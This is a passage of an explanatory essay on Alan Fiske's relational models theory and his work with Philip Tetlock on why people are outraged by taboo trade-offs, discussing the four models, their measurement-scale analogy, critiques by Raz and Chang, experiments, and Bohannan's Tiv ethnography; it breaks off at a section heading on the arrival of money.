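# Relational Models Theory and Outrage at Taboo Trade-offs

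## Taboo trade-offs and the four kinds of relationship

A taboo trade-off is an explicit comparison or exchange that people find morally offensive even to consider. It typically sets money against something they think should have no price, such as a child, a friendship or a vote. In the 1990s, the psychologist and anthropologist Alan Fiske and the political psychologist Philip Tetlock argued that people take offence when someone values something that belongs to one kind of social relationship in the terms of another, usually the market's.

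*Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) illustrates the idea with four meals. In the first, someone eats Thanksgiving dinner at home and then asks their mother for the bill. She would take it for a joke in poor taste, and if her child insisted, she would be bewildered and hurt, because she expects only a hug and some thanks. At a restaurant, a diner has to pay, and can expect the management to come after him if he leaves without doing so. When a colleague has a friend over for dinner, an offer of money would embarrass her and thanks alone would not be enough. The friend owes her a dinner in return. A guest at a White House state dinner can't pay for the meal or invite the president back, and shouldn't kiss him, but may go home feeling more loyal or indefinitely beholden.

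The food could be identical on all four tables, but the relationship between host and guest differs. A guest who offers the wrong thing in return implies that he sees a different relationship from the one his host thought they had. For example, a son who asks his mother for the bill treats her as if she ran a restaurant. The thought experiment is aimed at American readers, who will find it persuasive only as far as they recognise the reactions as their own.

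### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Most trade-offs offend nobody. When people spend money on groceries or a clean house, they make a routine trade-off, a choice between two ordinary goods. Trade-offs cause offense when one side is a sacred value. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent importance, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. Sacred values need not be religious. For example, racial equality is sacred to many liberals, and individual autonomy to some libertarians.

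A taboo trade-off weighs a sacred value against an ordinary one. The examples that Tetlock and colleagues gave American students included buying votes, buying organs for transplant, buying the right to adopt an orphan and paying someone else to serve one's jail sentence. A tragic trade-off is a forced choice between two sacred values. To compare the two kinds, the researchers wrote two versions of a story about a hospital director named Robert and a five-year-old, Johnny, who needs a new liver. In the tragic version, there is only one liver, and Robert must choose between Johnny and another boy who is just as sick. In the taboo version, Robert must choose between spending $1,000,000 to save Johnny and spending it on better equipment and on salaries that would attract good doctors.

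The definition of a taboo trade-off covers only explicit trade-offs. Few parents spend everything they own on their children's health and safety, as Fiske and Tetlock point out, so in practice parents do put a limit on what a child's safety is worth to them. They make the trade-off without stating it, and nobody minds. Tetlock and colleagues likewise describe a sacred value as one that a community declares, though its members' choices may contradict it. Whether a trade-off is taboo also depends on how people describe it, as well as on the goods involved. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who are outraged by a taboo trade-off will often go along with it once it is redescribed as routine or tragic.

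### The four relational models

The four dinners correspond to the four kinds of relationship in Fiske's theory. He calls each a relational model, meaning a mental pattern people use to organise and judge their dealings with one another. In *The Four Elementary Forms of Sociality*, Fiske (1992) argues that people in every culture build most of their social life from just these four models.

The mother's dinner is a case of communal sharing, in which members of a group treat one another as equivalent and don't keep track of who gives or takes what. Fiske's everyday example is the punch bowl at a party, from which people drink without having set shares or counting glasses. Membership alone entitles a person to what the group has and obliges them to give when another member is in need. Communal sharing is not always warm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Relational Models Theory*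 also counts racism as communal sharing, along with revenge in which any member of the enemy group will do as a victim, because in both cases people treat the members of a group as interchangeable.

The state dinner follows the authority ranking model. People are ranked, and they owe deference to those above them and protection to those below. Armies rely largely on this model, and Fiske and Tetlock give the comic example of a recruit who offers to salute if the drill sergeant will stop yelling at him. Brute force does not count as authority ranking. In *Meaning to Relate*, his most recent account, Fiske (2025) stresses that everyone involved, including the people at the bottom, sees the ranking as natural and legitimate.

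The colleague's dinner is an example of equality matching, in which people keep turns, favours and shares in balance. If one member of a car pool has driven three times and everyone else has driven five, that member owes two rides. An imbalance is acceptable for a while, as long as everyone knows how large it is. The principles of one person, one vote and an eye for an eye are also forms of equality matching.

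The restaurant runs on market pricing, in which people compare unlike things by ratios, such as dollars per pound, wages per hour or benefits against costs. Despite its name, market pricing does not require money. A judge who makes the sentence proportional to the crime is using it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Fiske's own examples include a university that grants a year's sabbatical for every seven years of teaching. Fiske stresses that it does not require selfishness or a wish to maximise anything either. The encyclopedia classes utilitarianism, the moral theory that judges acts by the total good and harm they do, as market pricing extended to all sentient life. A person could therefore cause the same kind of offence as putting a price on something just by weighing costs and benefits where others think they should not be weighed.

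Each model also resembles one of the standard scales of measurement. These range from categories, for communal sharing, up to ratios, for market pricing. Fiske and Tetlock derive some of their predictions about outrage from this ordering.

Actual relationships mix the models. Fiske describes two roommates who share their records freely and divide the petrol for a trip equally. One sells the other a bicycle, and whichever of them is the expert on a task gives the orders. People manage this easily because they apply different models to different aspects of the relationship. The result is awkward when two aspects get mixed up. Fiske and Tetlock imagine a guest at a diplomatic reception who explains that she need not return the invitation, since she had only crackers and water. The crackers had a market price, but she owes an invitation in return for an invitation, whatever she ate.

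Some interactions fit none of the four models. People mostly ignore strangers, stepping around them as they would a tree. A sociopath may fully understand all four models but use other people purely as tools.

### Implementation rules

To use any of the models, people need what Fiske calls implementation rules, the cultural rules and precedents that determine which model governs which things, people and occasions. The models alone don't determine which of them applies to dinner, for example. Authority ranking requires deference to superiors but leaves open whether the superiors are the old, the elected or the best qualified. Fiske holds that the models are universal and probably innate, while the rules vary from one culture to the next.

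Fiske and Tetlock take their best examples from West Africa, especially from the Moose (pronounced MOH-say) of Burkina Faso. Moose farmland is traditionally a commons, so asking a villager how many francs he would take for a millet field is as odd as asking an American to rent out the right to swim in the ocean. Neighbours will gladly thresh a man's grain or build his house, on the understanding that he feeds them and helps them when they need it. They are insulted if he offers them wages, although the same people work for wages when they migrate elsewhere. In the nineteenth century, however, respectable West Africans discussed how many brass rods to give for a wife or a slave, an exchange most modern readers would find abhorrent. When the French colonised the Moose and brought market pricing into work and the distribution of food, the Moose were shocked. They came to believe a myth that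 French parents kept accounts of what they spent on their children and, once the children were grown, handed them an itemised bill for their upbringing.

In Fiske's scheme, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the rules determine which model applies, who stands where in the relationship, what counts as an equal share or a mark of honour, which signs people use to show what relationship they are in, and how far a culture favours one model over the rest. Americans have long applied equality matching to elections, but the people who count as equals have changed from white male property owners over 21 to nearly all citizens over 18. Communal sharing also varies between cultures. Fiske writes that Americans and the Moose each think the other has no privacy. Moose kin share living space, food and child care to a degree that most Americans would find intolerable, and Americans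 who are close share private thoughts and feelings in a way the Moose would find inconceivable.

People within one culture also quarrel, sometimes bitterly, over the rules. Most Americans accept that they owe compassion to fellow beings, but they disagree about whether an owl or a two-month-old fetus is one.

This flexibility lets a theory with only four parts cover many customs, but it is also the part of the theory most open to criticism. If a culture can place anything under any model, a theorist can always say afterwards that whatever outraged people must have crossed a boundary. The explanation has content only if researchers establish which model people apply to a thing before measuring how angry they get. The theory gives limited help with this. In 1992 Fiske wrote that researchers knew comparatively little about how implementation rules form, and in 2025 he still had no theory of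 how people and societies choose among the possibilities.

### Where the theory came from

After two years as the Peace Corps country director in Burkina Faso, Fiske lived and did fieldwork in a very small Moose village there from 1980 to 1982. By his own account, the theory grew out of those years, when he saw the same four patterns again and again in every part of village life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to an earlier attempt to combine ideas about norms from the sociologist Max Weber, the psychologist Jean Piaget and the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, which Fiske then explored among the Moose. If so, he arrived with at least part of the scheme in mind, and what he saw there is weaker evidence for it than if he had first discovered the patterns in the village. He published the theory at book length in 1991 as *Structures of Social Life*, which includes the most detailed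 formal definitions of the models, and the 1992 paper gave psychologists a shorter version.

Tetlock had studied how American senators and members of the British and Italian parliaments reason when their values conflict, and found that they seldom weigh one value openly against another. His value pluralism model says that when scarcity forces officials to make such a choice, they hide it, postpone it or hand it to someone else. The 1997 paper combined this work with Fiske's. Fiske's models described where the boundaries lie, and Tetlock's work described how people behave when someone crosses a boundary or has to cross one. Most of the paper is argument. It illustrates its hypotheses with anecdotes and ethnography, and only a few have pilot data behind them.

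Fiske and Tetlock wanted to refine the sociologist Émile Durkheim's division of social life into a sacred and a secular realm by replacing the two realms with four models. They also had in mind the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued in 1983 that different social goods belong to separate "spheres of justice", each with its own standard of fair distribution, and that having more money should not give people an advantage in other spheres.

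### Mismatch, or something that comes with it?

Tetlock's two papers define the offence slightly differently. In the 1997 definition, a taboo trade-off violates people's sense of the integrity of a relationship and of the values that rest on it. In the 2000 paper, it weighs something infinitely important against something that is not, and it need not involve a relationship. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their model at first contained no assumptions about what people hold sacred, and they use Fiske's relational models to fill the gap. But a violation of a sacred value can occur without a relational mismatch, and the reverse is also possible. A community might fiercely defend a sacred value whatever relationship it belongs to, and a relational mismatch, in which someone applies one model's terms to something that people think another model governs, might be no more than bad manners.

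Outrage at taboo trade-offs may also have other explanations. Fiske and Tetlock mention in a footnote that people may forbid the sale of certain things to keep the rich from exploiting the poor and the poor from entering "deals of desperation". Someone who objects to a market in kidneys for that reason is worried about poverty and may have no view about relationships. Tetlock and colleagues also drew their taboo examples from goods and services that Americans could not legally buy or sell, so some of the anger they recorded may have been at law-breaking.

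The Thanksgiving bill avoids both difficulties, since nobody at the table is desperate and asking for a bill is legal. But the mother might be hurt because the request suggests that her son does not love her, and she might be just as hurt if he gave her that impression in a way that had nothing to do with money. The outrage could come from the mismatch of relationships itself or from something that usually accompanies a mismatch, such as the prospect of exploitation, a broken law, or what the proposal reveals about the person who makes it. Finding out which requires evidence from cases where the relationship changes while the goods, the price and the circumstances of the people involved stay the same.

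## How a mismatch between relationships is supposed to cause outrage

Fiske and Tetlock argue that each kind of relationship gives meaning to some comparisons but not others. Their hypotheses on taboo trade-offs (5 to 7d) describe how a comparison that is meaningless within a relationship leads to anger.

### What each model lets people compare

Under hypothesis 5, people find a trade-off natural only if it uses operations that are meaningful in the relationship at hand. Which operations are meaningful follows from the similarity between the four models and the scales of measurement that the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished in 1946. Stevens classified scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing the information they record. In an example from *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units of length, so a claim about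 lengths is meaningful only if converting between them doesn't affect whether it is true. DePaul University's *Applicable Properties and Permissible Transformations for Four Types of Measurement Scales* lists the changes that each scale allows, and the table below matches them to the models.

| Relational model | Type of scale | Changes that keep the meaning | What people can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
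| Communal sharing | Categories | Any new labels, as long as different things keep different labels | Who belongs and who does not |
| Authority ranking | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Who stands above whom |
| Equality matching | Intervals | Adding a number, or multiplying by a positive one | How large an imbalance is |
| Market pricing | Ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | How many times as much one thing is worth as another |

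Military ranks, for example, only form an order. Suppose one clerk scores a captain 1, a colonel 2 and a general 3, and another clerk scores them 1, 2 and 100. Both are right, since both keep the ranks in order. But a general is worth three captains on the first clerk's scores and a hundred on the second's. So nobody can tell from the ranks alone how many captains a general is worth, or whether the gap between general and colonel is wider than the gap between colonel and captain.

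We can meaningfully compare differences on an interval scale, but not ratios. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But the second temperature is twice the first in Celsius and only about 1.4 times the first in Fahrenheit.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives social counterparts. The organisers of an election debate can give every candidate five more minutes and keep the candidates equal, but not if they give the extra time to only one. A prince may speak for five minutes longer without upsetting anyone's rank, as long as the king still speaks longest. If judges added five years to every prison sentence, they would treat all convicts alike but distort the proportions between sentences. Sentences of one and ten years would become six and fifteen, so the longer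 would be only two and a half times the shorter instead of ten times. In communal sharing, any two members of the group could trade places without changing anything.

Fiske and Tetlock support hypothesis 5 mainly with imaginary cases in which people run into these limits. Enemies exchanging prisoners can easily trade a general for a general, but they expect more argument over how many lieutenants to give for two generals. If senior officers attempt a coup, a soldier can't add up his duty to two field marshals, six generals and three admirals and compare the total with his loyalty to the commander-in-chief. Someone whose close friends split into groups of five and three can't choose a side by counting friendships. Any accounting damages a communal relationship. A lover who offers five smiles for holding hands twice seems not to understand what smiles are for, and a mother who offers to nurse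 her sick child for $30 an hour, with time and a half for overtime, has repudiated her love.

A car pool example shows a limit of equality matching. Four people take turns driving to work, and a fifth asks to join. Because her Mercedes is quieter and more comfortable than the other cars, she proposes to drive every eighth time instead of every fifth. The members know how to deal with a missed turn, but now they would have to decide how many ordinary rides a ride in a Mercedes is worth. Fiske and Tetlock put the implied rate at 8/5, which compares her proposed share of the driving with an equal share. The rate is higher if her share is compared with each of the other members' shares. Over forty days she would drive five times and the others 8.75 times each, so each of her rides would count for 1.75 of theirs. Fiske and Tetlock expect the members to find the proposal selfish and somewhat offensive,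 and to doubt that she would ever share turns properly.

The members of the car pool could do this sum, because turns are counted from zero. Someone who has driven three times has driven 60 per cent as often as someone who has driven five times. Fiske and Tetlock themselves point out that people weigh comfort against cost whenever they choose a car to buy. The members do not use ratios because they treat one ride as equal to any other, which the mathematics does not require them to do. The likeness to measurement scales describes which calculations people accept within a relationship, but it does not explain why they accept only those.

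Relational models theory helps show why no price for a sacred value is high enough. *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation* (Rai and Fiske, 2011) matches each model to a mathematical structure. Market pricing has the structure of an Archimedean ordered field, where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and enough of a smaller quantity always exceeds a larger one. If a child's life has a place on this scale, some number of dollars must exceed it. Anyone who puts a price on the child's life, however high, therefore denies that it is sacred.

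### Why a meaningless comparison gives offence

Questions without answers do not usually make people angry. Nobody takes offence at being asked whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives as an example of things with no basis for comparison. To explain why some comparisons cause anger, Fiske and Tetlock borrow the concept of constitutive incommensurability from the philosopher Joseph Raz. In their version, two values are constitutively incommensurable if people believe that weighing one against the other undermines it.

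Raz gives the example of being offered a large sum of money to leave one's spouse for a month. Most people would refuse and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Raz believes that this attitude is part of what companionship is. In his view, people who think companionship and money are comparable are not mistaken, but they are incapable of companionship. Fiske and Tetlock summarize this idea as "to compare is to destroy."

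Ruth Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, replies that Raz asks too much of friends. Someone can judge a friendship to be worth more than a dollar and still be a perfectly good friend, although someone who would give up a friendship for a dollar does not know what friendship is. Chang also points out that if friendship is incomparable with money, then money is equally incomparable with friendship, so believing this can't express any special regard for friendship. She prefers to say that a close friendship may be better than a million dollars, and that adding more dollars would not change this.

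Chang's objections are a problem for Fiske and Tetlock as well as for Raz, even though Fiske and Tetlock need only a claim about what people believe, whereas Raz makes a claim about what friendship is. A man who tells his friend that their friendship is worth more than any amount of money is making a comparison, but the friend would probably be touched. He would be insulted if the man named a figure. People seem to object less to comparison as such than to an exchange rate, an amount for which the speaker would give the friendship up. The symmetry is also a problem, because a relation that holds equally in both directions can't explain why trade-offs in one direction would cause more offence than trade-offs in the other, as Fiske and Tetlock predict.

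Observers also judge the person who proposes the trade-off. Most people find their own culture's rules about relationships so obvious that they can't imagine a reasonable person seeing things differently. When someone does, Fiske and Tetlock argue, observers attribute it to his character and conclude that he is tactless at best and insane or evil at worst. If a father seriously considers what his child is worth in dollars, for example, they conclude that he is not a true father.

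A mismatch also threatens other people's relationships. If a mother's care or an officer's authority turns out to be negotiable, observers can no longer take for granted what such relationships are. Fiske and Tetlock expect observers to react with anything from anxiety to rage, and to want to punish the offender. In their account, punishment restores the model that the offender breached. For example, corporal punishment reasserts an authority's power, and ostracism reminds offenders that they depend on the group.

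In pilot research that Fiske and Tetlock describe, Tetlock, Peterson and Lerner (1996) found that participants who thought a person immoral and irrational for making a taboo trade-off were also likely to feel anger and disgust, and to want nothing more to do with that person. Fiske and Tetlock conclude that outrage is a single response. But the same correlations would appear if people got angry first and formed a low opinion of the offender afterwards, or if something other than a breach of relationship had made them angry.

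Rai and Fiske argue that people in any relationship have opportunities to exploit one another, and that relationships would collapse if people had no motive to restrain themselves and sanction others. They think such motives form the core of morality, and they name one for each model: unity for communal sharing, hierarchy for authority ranking, equality for equality matching and proportionality for market pricing. Whether an act is right or wrong then depends on the relationship. Equal shares, for example, are fair under equality matching but unfair where people expect rank or merit to count. Within a communal group, it is despicable to weigh members against each other like commodities, and a parent offered a million dollars for a daughter does not bargain for a higher price.

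Rai and Fiske use this account to explain why some disputes about costs and benefits remain unresolved. Scientists who experiment on animals often argue that killing a small number of animals saves many more human lives. Animal rights activists may remain unmoved even if they accept the numbers, because they see people and animals as belonging to one community in which nobody may make that trade.

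This argument about what morality is for gives a reason to expect people to defend their relationships. It also fills a gap in the 1997 paper by treating a confusing proposal as a wrong against someone. It does not establish that people who get angry about a price are defending a relationship.

### Trade-offs that cross from one model to another

Hypothesis 6 concerns people's habit of keeping the models apart. The guest at the diplomatic reception sits where her seniority places her, eats food that her host bought at market prices, and leaves owing an invitation in return. She has no reason to weigh these things against each other. Fiske and Tetlock predict that if someone forces her to, she will redefine the situation or avoid the comparison in some other way.

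Hypotheses 7a to 7c describe what happens when people can't avoid trade-offs between relational models. According to 7a, they take offence when asked to trade things that belong to different models. Americans are used to a Senate in which every state has two seats, and to an income tax that rises with income, but they would be shocked by a proposal to allocate Senate seats by how much federal income tax each state pays. Fiske and Tetlock also imagine an entrepreneur who offers $3,000,000 for a beautiful old cemetery, including the corpses, so that she can turn it into a horror amusement park with a brothel attached. Raising the offer to $5,000,000 would not make it more acceptable. This case is weaker evidence, since most people would object to the park even if she got the land for free.

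Hypothesis 7b predicts that people will be anxious and have difficulty acting when they must choose openly between values that come from different models. Parents who ask how much to spend on a daughter's wedding face such a choice, because they don't want to put a figure on their love for her. People take price tags off presents for the same reason. Hypothesis 7c concerns choices between relationships, such as when a soldier can visit his dying mother only by deserting his post. Fiske and Tetlock expect these choices to cause more confusion and anxiety when the relationships are of different types.

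This last prediction fits awkwardly with hypothesis 5, under which communal sharing gives people no means of weighing one tie against another. Fiske and Tetlock's own example is the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose between her two children. Both relationships are communal, and it is hard to think of a worse choice. They call it an extreme case and argue that having to choose is often more destructive than the loss that follows. But if a tragic trade-off within one model can be this terrible, the distress of a choice must depend heavily on what is at stake, whether or not the choice crosses a boundary between models.

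### Distance and direction

In hypothesis 7d, their most specific prediction, Fiske and Tetlock put the models in the order communal sharing, authority ranking, equality matching, market pricing. They suggest that people in most cultures give the most moral weight to the first and the least to the last. They think the same order reflects how complex the models are, when children acquire them and how far back they go in evolution. They predict that the distress, outrage and confusion a trade-off causes depends on how far apart the two models are in this order, and that moves towards market pricing cause more offence than moves away from it.

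Fiske and Tetlock discuss most of the twelve possible moves but do not list them all, so a few of the examples below come from other parts of their paper. The last example only illustrates a general remark.

| Model people expect | Model someone applies | Steps | Example | Expected reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Towards market pricing** | | | | |
| Communal sharing | Market pricing | 3 | Offering to buy someone's kidney | Outrage at depravity, the worst case |
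| Communal sharing | Equality matching | 2 | Offering an eye in exchange for a kidney | Wrong and often grotesque |
| Authority ranking | Market pricing | 2 | Bribing a candidate's supporter to endorse the opponent | Corrupt |
| Communal sharing | Authority ranking | 1 | Moving high-status patients up the list for a transplant | Sometimes reprehensible, rarely evil |
| Authority ranking | Equality matching | 1 | Refusing to stay late for the boss because it is one's turn to cook | Foolish and strange |
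| Equality matching | Market pricing | 1 | Paying another man to serve as one's substitute in the American Civil War | Wrong to people today, but not inhuman |
| **Away from market pricing** | | | | |
| Market pricing | Equality matching | 1 | Charging everyone the same amount of tax | Milder than the reverse |
| Equality matching | Authority ranking | 1 | Missing one's turn in the car pool because the boss wants a project finished | Annoying, not shocking |
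| Authority ranking | Communal sharing | 1 | Giving the president a warm kiss at a state dinner | Inappropriate |
| Market pricing | Authority ranking | 2 | Government interference in a market | Resented, but less than the sale of a government |
| Equality matching | Communal sharing | 2 | Thanking a friend for dinner and never returning the invitation | A faux pas |
| Market pricing | Communal sharing | 3 | Treating a customer as one of the family | May even seem nice |

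Everyday life offers some support for the asymmetry. People may buy a birthday present, but it is crass to sell one they have received. Fiske and Tetlock report a similar rule among the Moose. Mourners may buy a sheep or goat to offer to a dead person. The men who officiate keep the animals and may eat or breed them, but must not sell them. When one officiant who needed cash sold some, everyone feared he would suffer supernatural punishment, perhaps death.

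Fiske and Tetlock also cite the anthropologist Paul Bohannan's work on the Tiv of northern Nigeria. Tiv men respected anyone who turned food into prestige goods such as brass rods and cattle, and prestige goods into wives and children. They scorned conversions in the opposite direction, which people made only in desperation. This is good evidence that direction matters, but it does not support Fiske and Tetlock's particular order, because food, which Tiv kin were supposed to share communally, ranked lowest.

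The measurement scales suggest another reason for the asymmetry. Someone who knows the price of everything can rank goods or sort them into groups by ignoring some of the information, but someone who has only a ranking must make up numbers to arrive at prices. Only a move towards market pricing therefore requires people to invent an exchange rate. Fiske and Tetlock do not make this argument, and attribute the asymmetry to the greater moral weight of the communal end of the order.

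Whether a move away from market pricing seems kind depends on who makes it. A restaurant owner who treats a hungry customer as family and feeds him for free is kind. A customer who treats the owner as family and leaves with a hug instead of paying has cheated him. Both replace market pricing with communal sharing, but the owner bears the cost of his own generosity, while the customer makes the owner bear it.

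The number of steps between models is also hard to interpret. In a footnote, Fiske and Tetlock leave it to future research whether the distances between the models form an ordinal, interval or ratio scale. If the scale is only ordinal, nobody can say whether the step from communal sharing to authority ranking is larger than the two steps from authority ranking to market pricing. The theory would then give no reason to think a bribe worse than priority for high-status transplant patients. The move from communal sharing to market pricing should still be the worst, however, because it spans all the other moves in that direction.

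Fiske and Tetlock call the order a general tendency and list exceptions. In Melanesia and some hunting and gathering societies, people seem to value equality matching above authority ranking and at times above communal sharing. Authority ranking may come first in some Asian cultures, and some Americans appear to put market pricing ahead of everything except communal sharing. Fiske and Tetlock did not know whether people in these groups also judge trade-offs differently. Relationships of the same type also vary in importance. People might forgive a woman who leaves a close friend behind for a job at twice the salary, but not one who abandons her baby for it. The usual examples of three-step moves involve children, bodies and lives, so a fair test of distance has to compare relationships that matter equally to people. Experimenters have since tested the order directly.

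### Is a taboo trade-off a category error?

Fiske and Tetlock sometimes describe people facing a taboo trade-off as "perplexed or confused" by a problem that is "unintelligible" in the terms of the relationship. If so, the proposal would be a category error, like asking how tasty the number four is. This description fits some of their cases. For example, a professor who got a 12 per cent raise on her first promotion can't work out from rank alone how much she should get on her next one, which may puzzle her but gives her no reason to be outraged.

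A parent offered a million dollars for a daughter understands what the buyer wants and what he would pay, and is angry for exactly that reason. In Fiske and Tetlock's own examples from West Africa, people could understand an offer and still find it shameful, or be puzzled by one without being outraged. In the nineteenth century, an offer to sell one's child into slavery for food was perfectly comprehensible and deeply humiliating. A question about the price of a millet field was merely bizarre or ridiculous.

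An experiment by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas (2001), described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also counts against the idea that such comparisons baffle people. Beattie and Barlas distinguished commodities, currencies that stand in for them, and "noncommodities" such as friendship, which lose some of their value when people trade them. Participants tended to choose noncommodities over the other two. They found choices between noncommodities and currencies the easiest, although one would expect these to be difficult if hypothesis 7b were true. Beattie and Barlas concluded that people were following a rule rather than calculating. A rule that friends come before money would also explain why people resent being asked to calculate.

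A taboo trade-off is more accurately described as a breach of a rule than as a misunderstanding. When a buyer offers a parent money for a child, the parent understands the suggestion that he or she might be willing to sell, just as a mother understands a son who asks her for the bill.

### Is the theory circular?

If the only evidence that people place kidneys under communal sharing is that they get angry when someone offers to buy one, then explaining the anger by communal sharing just restates it. This is a real danger because implementation rules are so flexible.

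Britain's poll tax, which Fiske and Tetlock mention in passing, illustrates the problem. They place income tax under market pricing, since people pay in proportion to what they earn. A poll tax charges everyone the same amount, so it applies equality matching, which is only one step from market pricing and should cause little offence. Yet they say the poll tax brought down Margaret Thatcher's government. A defender of the theory could reply that opponents saw taxation as communal, with each person giving what they could afford, so the poll tax moved it two steps towards market pricing. That may be true, but unless someone had established how people saw taxation before the poll tax provoked them, the theory would be equally consistent with outrage and with its absence.

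Rai and Fiske are similarly flexible in explaining the actions of Lieutenant William Calley, who led the American soldiers who massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. In a footnote, they suggest that he may have regarded the Vietnamese as a polluting threat to his group (unity), felt bound by orders (hierarchy), wanted to even the score for American deaths (equality), or believed that the killings would weaken the enemy's morale (proportionality). Picking one motive afterwards is not informative when all four can explain the same act.

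Rai and Fiske also describe signs of each model that an observer can record before anyone proposes a trade, which could avoid the circular reasoning. People establish communal sharing through touch, shared food, matching marks or clothes and movement in unison. They show authority through size, height and who goes first, and equality through turns, lotteries and one-for-one exchange. In market pricing they rely on symbols, above all money.

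Researchers can also look at whether people keep track of what they give and owe each other. Rai and Fiske cite 1984 experiments by the psychologist Margaret Clark in which people worked on a task with a partner. Friends were more likely than strangers to use pens of the same colour, which suggests that they did not care who got the credit. Researchers could use a measure like this to identify communal relationships before asking how people would feel about a price. Alternatively, one group could report who owes what to whom in a relationship, and a separate group could rate how offensive a trade-off is.

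Classifying relationships independently would also allow predictions that don't follow from a simple dislike of money. If people place kidneys under communal sharing, they should object to swapping a kidney for an eye, though less strongly than to selling a kidney. Someone who objects only to money should not object to the swap.

The 1996 pilot research offers evidence that is weak but of the right kind, because researchers can record people's politics separately from their outrage. Libertarians, who favour markets in more areas of life than most people do, were less offended than conservative Republicans, liberal Democrats or radical socialists by proposals to buy and sell votes and organs. Radical socialists, who think markets should have a very limited role, were much more offended than the other groups by routine market transactions. Both results fit the idea that people are outraged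 when a trade breaks their rules about where market pricing belongs. But libertarians and socialists also disagree about whether markets exploit the poor, which could produce the same pattern.

### Trade-offs that people make without saying so

Parents commonly and quietly limit what they spend on a child's safety. Fiske and Tetlock accept the economists' point that every choice has an opportunity cost, meaning what a person could have done instead. But they deny that people therefore compare everything by a single measure of utility. Habits and institutions settle most of these choices, so people never have to make the comparison.

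Trouble starts when events force people to compare relationships openly. Fiske and Tetlock imagine a lawyer, up for partnership, who is about to take his wife out for their anniversary when a senior partner says she needs him to work past midnight. For years a routine had divided his time between his marriage and the firm, so neither his wife nor the firm had to learn which mattered more to him. Now he has to show a preference, and he may damage one relationship or both. The theory predicts that this open choice will be worse than the silent one because an explicit comparison, unlike a routine, calls everyone's understanding of the relationship into question.

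Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked participants to act as regulators at the US Food and Drug Administration and decide whether to allow a drug against blood clots. The drug would save 300, 600 or 900 people, and its side effects would kill none, 100 or 300. Some participants decided anonymously, while others had to answer publicly for their decision. When the drug was not yet on the market and would kill some people while saving more, public accountability made participants much more likely to want to delay the decision for a year, although they knew that a safer drug was very unlikely to appear in that time. Many passed the decision to another agency when they could. The experiment supports the claim that people avoid painful trade-offs when others are watching. But it does not show that participants were avoiding a mismatch between relationships, because they were weighing lives against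 lives, which is a tragic trade-off.

Making a trade-off explicit is also not enough to make it taboo. A woman who moves across the country for a better-paid job may give up a close friendship for money, and she can tell her friend so without causing outrage. She could not, without outrage, accept the same money from someone who wanted the friendship to end. Many workers likewise accept higher wages for jobs that expose them to carcinogens, though most people would refuse a lump sum for the same exposure. Raz explains that friendship competes legitimately with work and other parts of a life, whereas a person who takes cash to end a friendship has put it up for sale.

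Chang thinks a simple ranking could explain the same behaviour. People might prefer friendship to money but want most of all to avoid exchanging friendship directly for money. They would then refuse to sell a friend even though they could compare the two goods. But even a direct exchange can be acceptable. Chang would trade her toaster oven to save a human life, and hardly anyone would think less of her. She would be giving up an ordinary good to protect a sacred one, not selling the life.

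## Evidence from fieldwork, questionnaires and memory errors that the four models exist

The relational explanation of outrage assumes that people have four distinct mental models of relationships and that different cultures assign the same goods to different models. Researchers can test both claims without provoking outrage. Fieldwork mostly tests how cultures assign goods, while questionnaires and studies of everyday mistakes test whether there are four models.

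### Food, brass rods and wives among the Tiv

The best-known evidence that people sort goods into separate moral classes is Paul Bohannan's work from the 1950s on the Tiv, who admired men for turning food into prestige goods and scorned them for doing the reverse. Röschenthaler (2010), in *Tauschsphären* ("Spheres of Exchange"), describes Bohannan's three classes of goods. Yams, vegetables, chickens and pots belonged to the lowest class. Tiv women sold most of these in marketplaces, where everyone haggled and tried to make a profit. The second class consisted of horses, cattle, brass rods, a white cloth, ritual offices and, before colonial rule, slaves. Igbo traders once brought two horses to a marketplace, but this was so odd that nobody bought them. The highest class consisted of rights in women and their children, and heads of families exchanged daughters as wives.

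Bohannan called an exchange within one class a conveyance and an exchange between classes a conversion. Maurer (2006) explains in *The Anthropology of Money* that only conversions were morally charged. A Tiv man in need would ask his relatives for help before selling a cow to buy food.

It is hard to say which relational models these classes correspond to. If we count food, the lowest class, as communal, it contradicts Fiske and Tetlock's order. Tiv also sold food for profit, and if we count it as a market good, market pricing is at the bottom, as Fiske and Tetlock expect. But the top class still doesn't fit, because giving a daughter and receiving one looks like equality matching, which they rank third of four. Bohannan could not have asked the Tiv which models applied, because he was writing more than thirty years before Fiske published the theory.

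The Tiv may also have had more practical reasons to avoid conversions. In a critique in *Anthro Classics Online* (2010), a series on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, Keith Hart points out that food is bulky, cheap and quick to rot, while prestige goods are the opposite. Without all-purpose money, it was difficult to trade one for the other. Hart asks how many peas it would take to buy a slave. This explains why conversions were rare and why a man could be proud of an upward one. It explains the scorn for downward conversions less well, although people might look down on anyone who gave up lasting wealth for something that would soon rot.

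Other anthropologists whom Röschenthaler reviews think the barriers served the interests of older men. Mary Douglas and Baron Isherwood compared the Tiv elders with those of the Lele in central Africa, who insisted on marriage payments in goods, not money. Young Lele men could earn wages and the elders could not, so the elders would have lost control over who married whom if they had accepted cash. On this view, indignation about money protected the elders' privilege. Fiske and Tetlock could reply that the elders were defending a relationship of authority, as the theory predicts. But then we can't tell from this case whether people get angry to defend a relationship or to defend what they gain from it. Still other anthropologists think the barriers protected the poor by keeping ambitious men from turning everyone's food into status, which is close to Fiske and Tetlock's point about deals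 of desperation.

### What happened when money arrived

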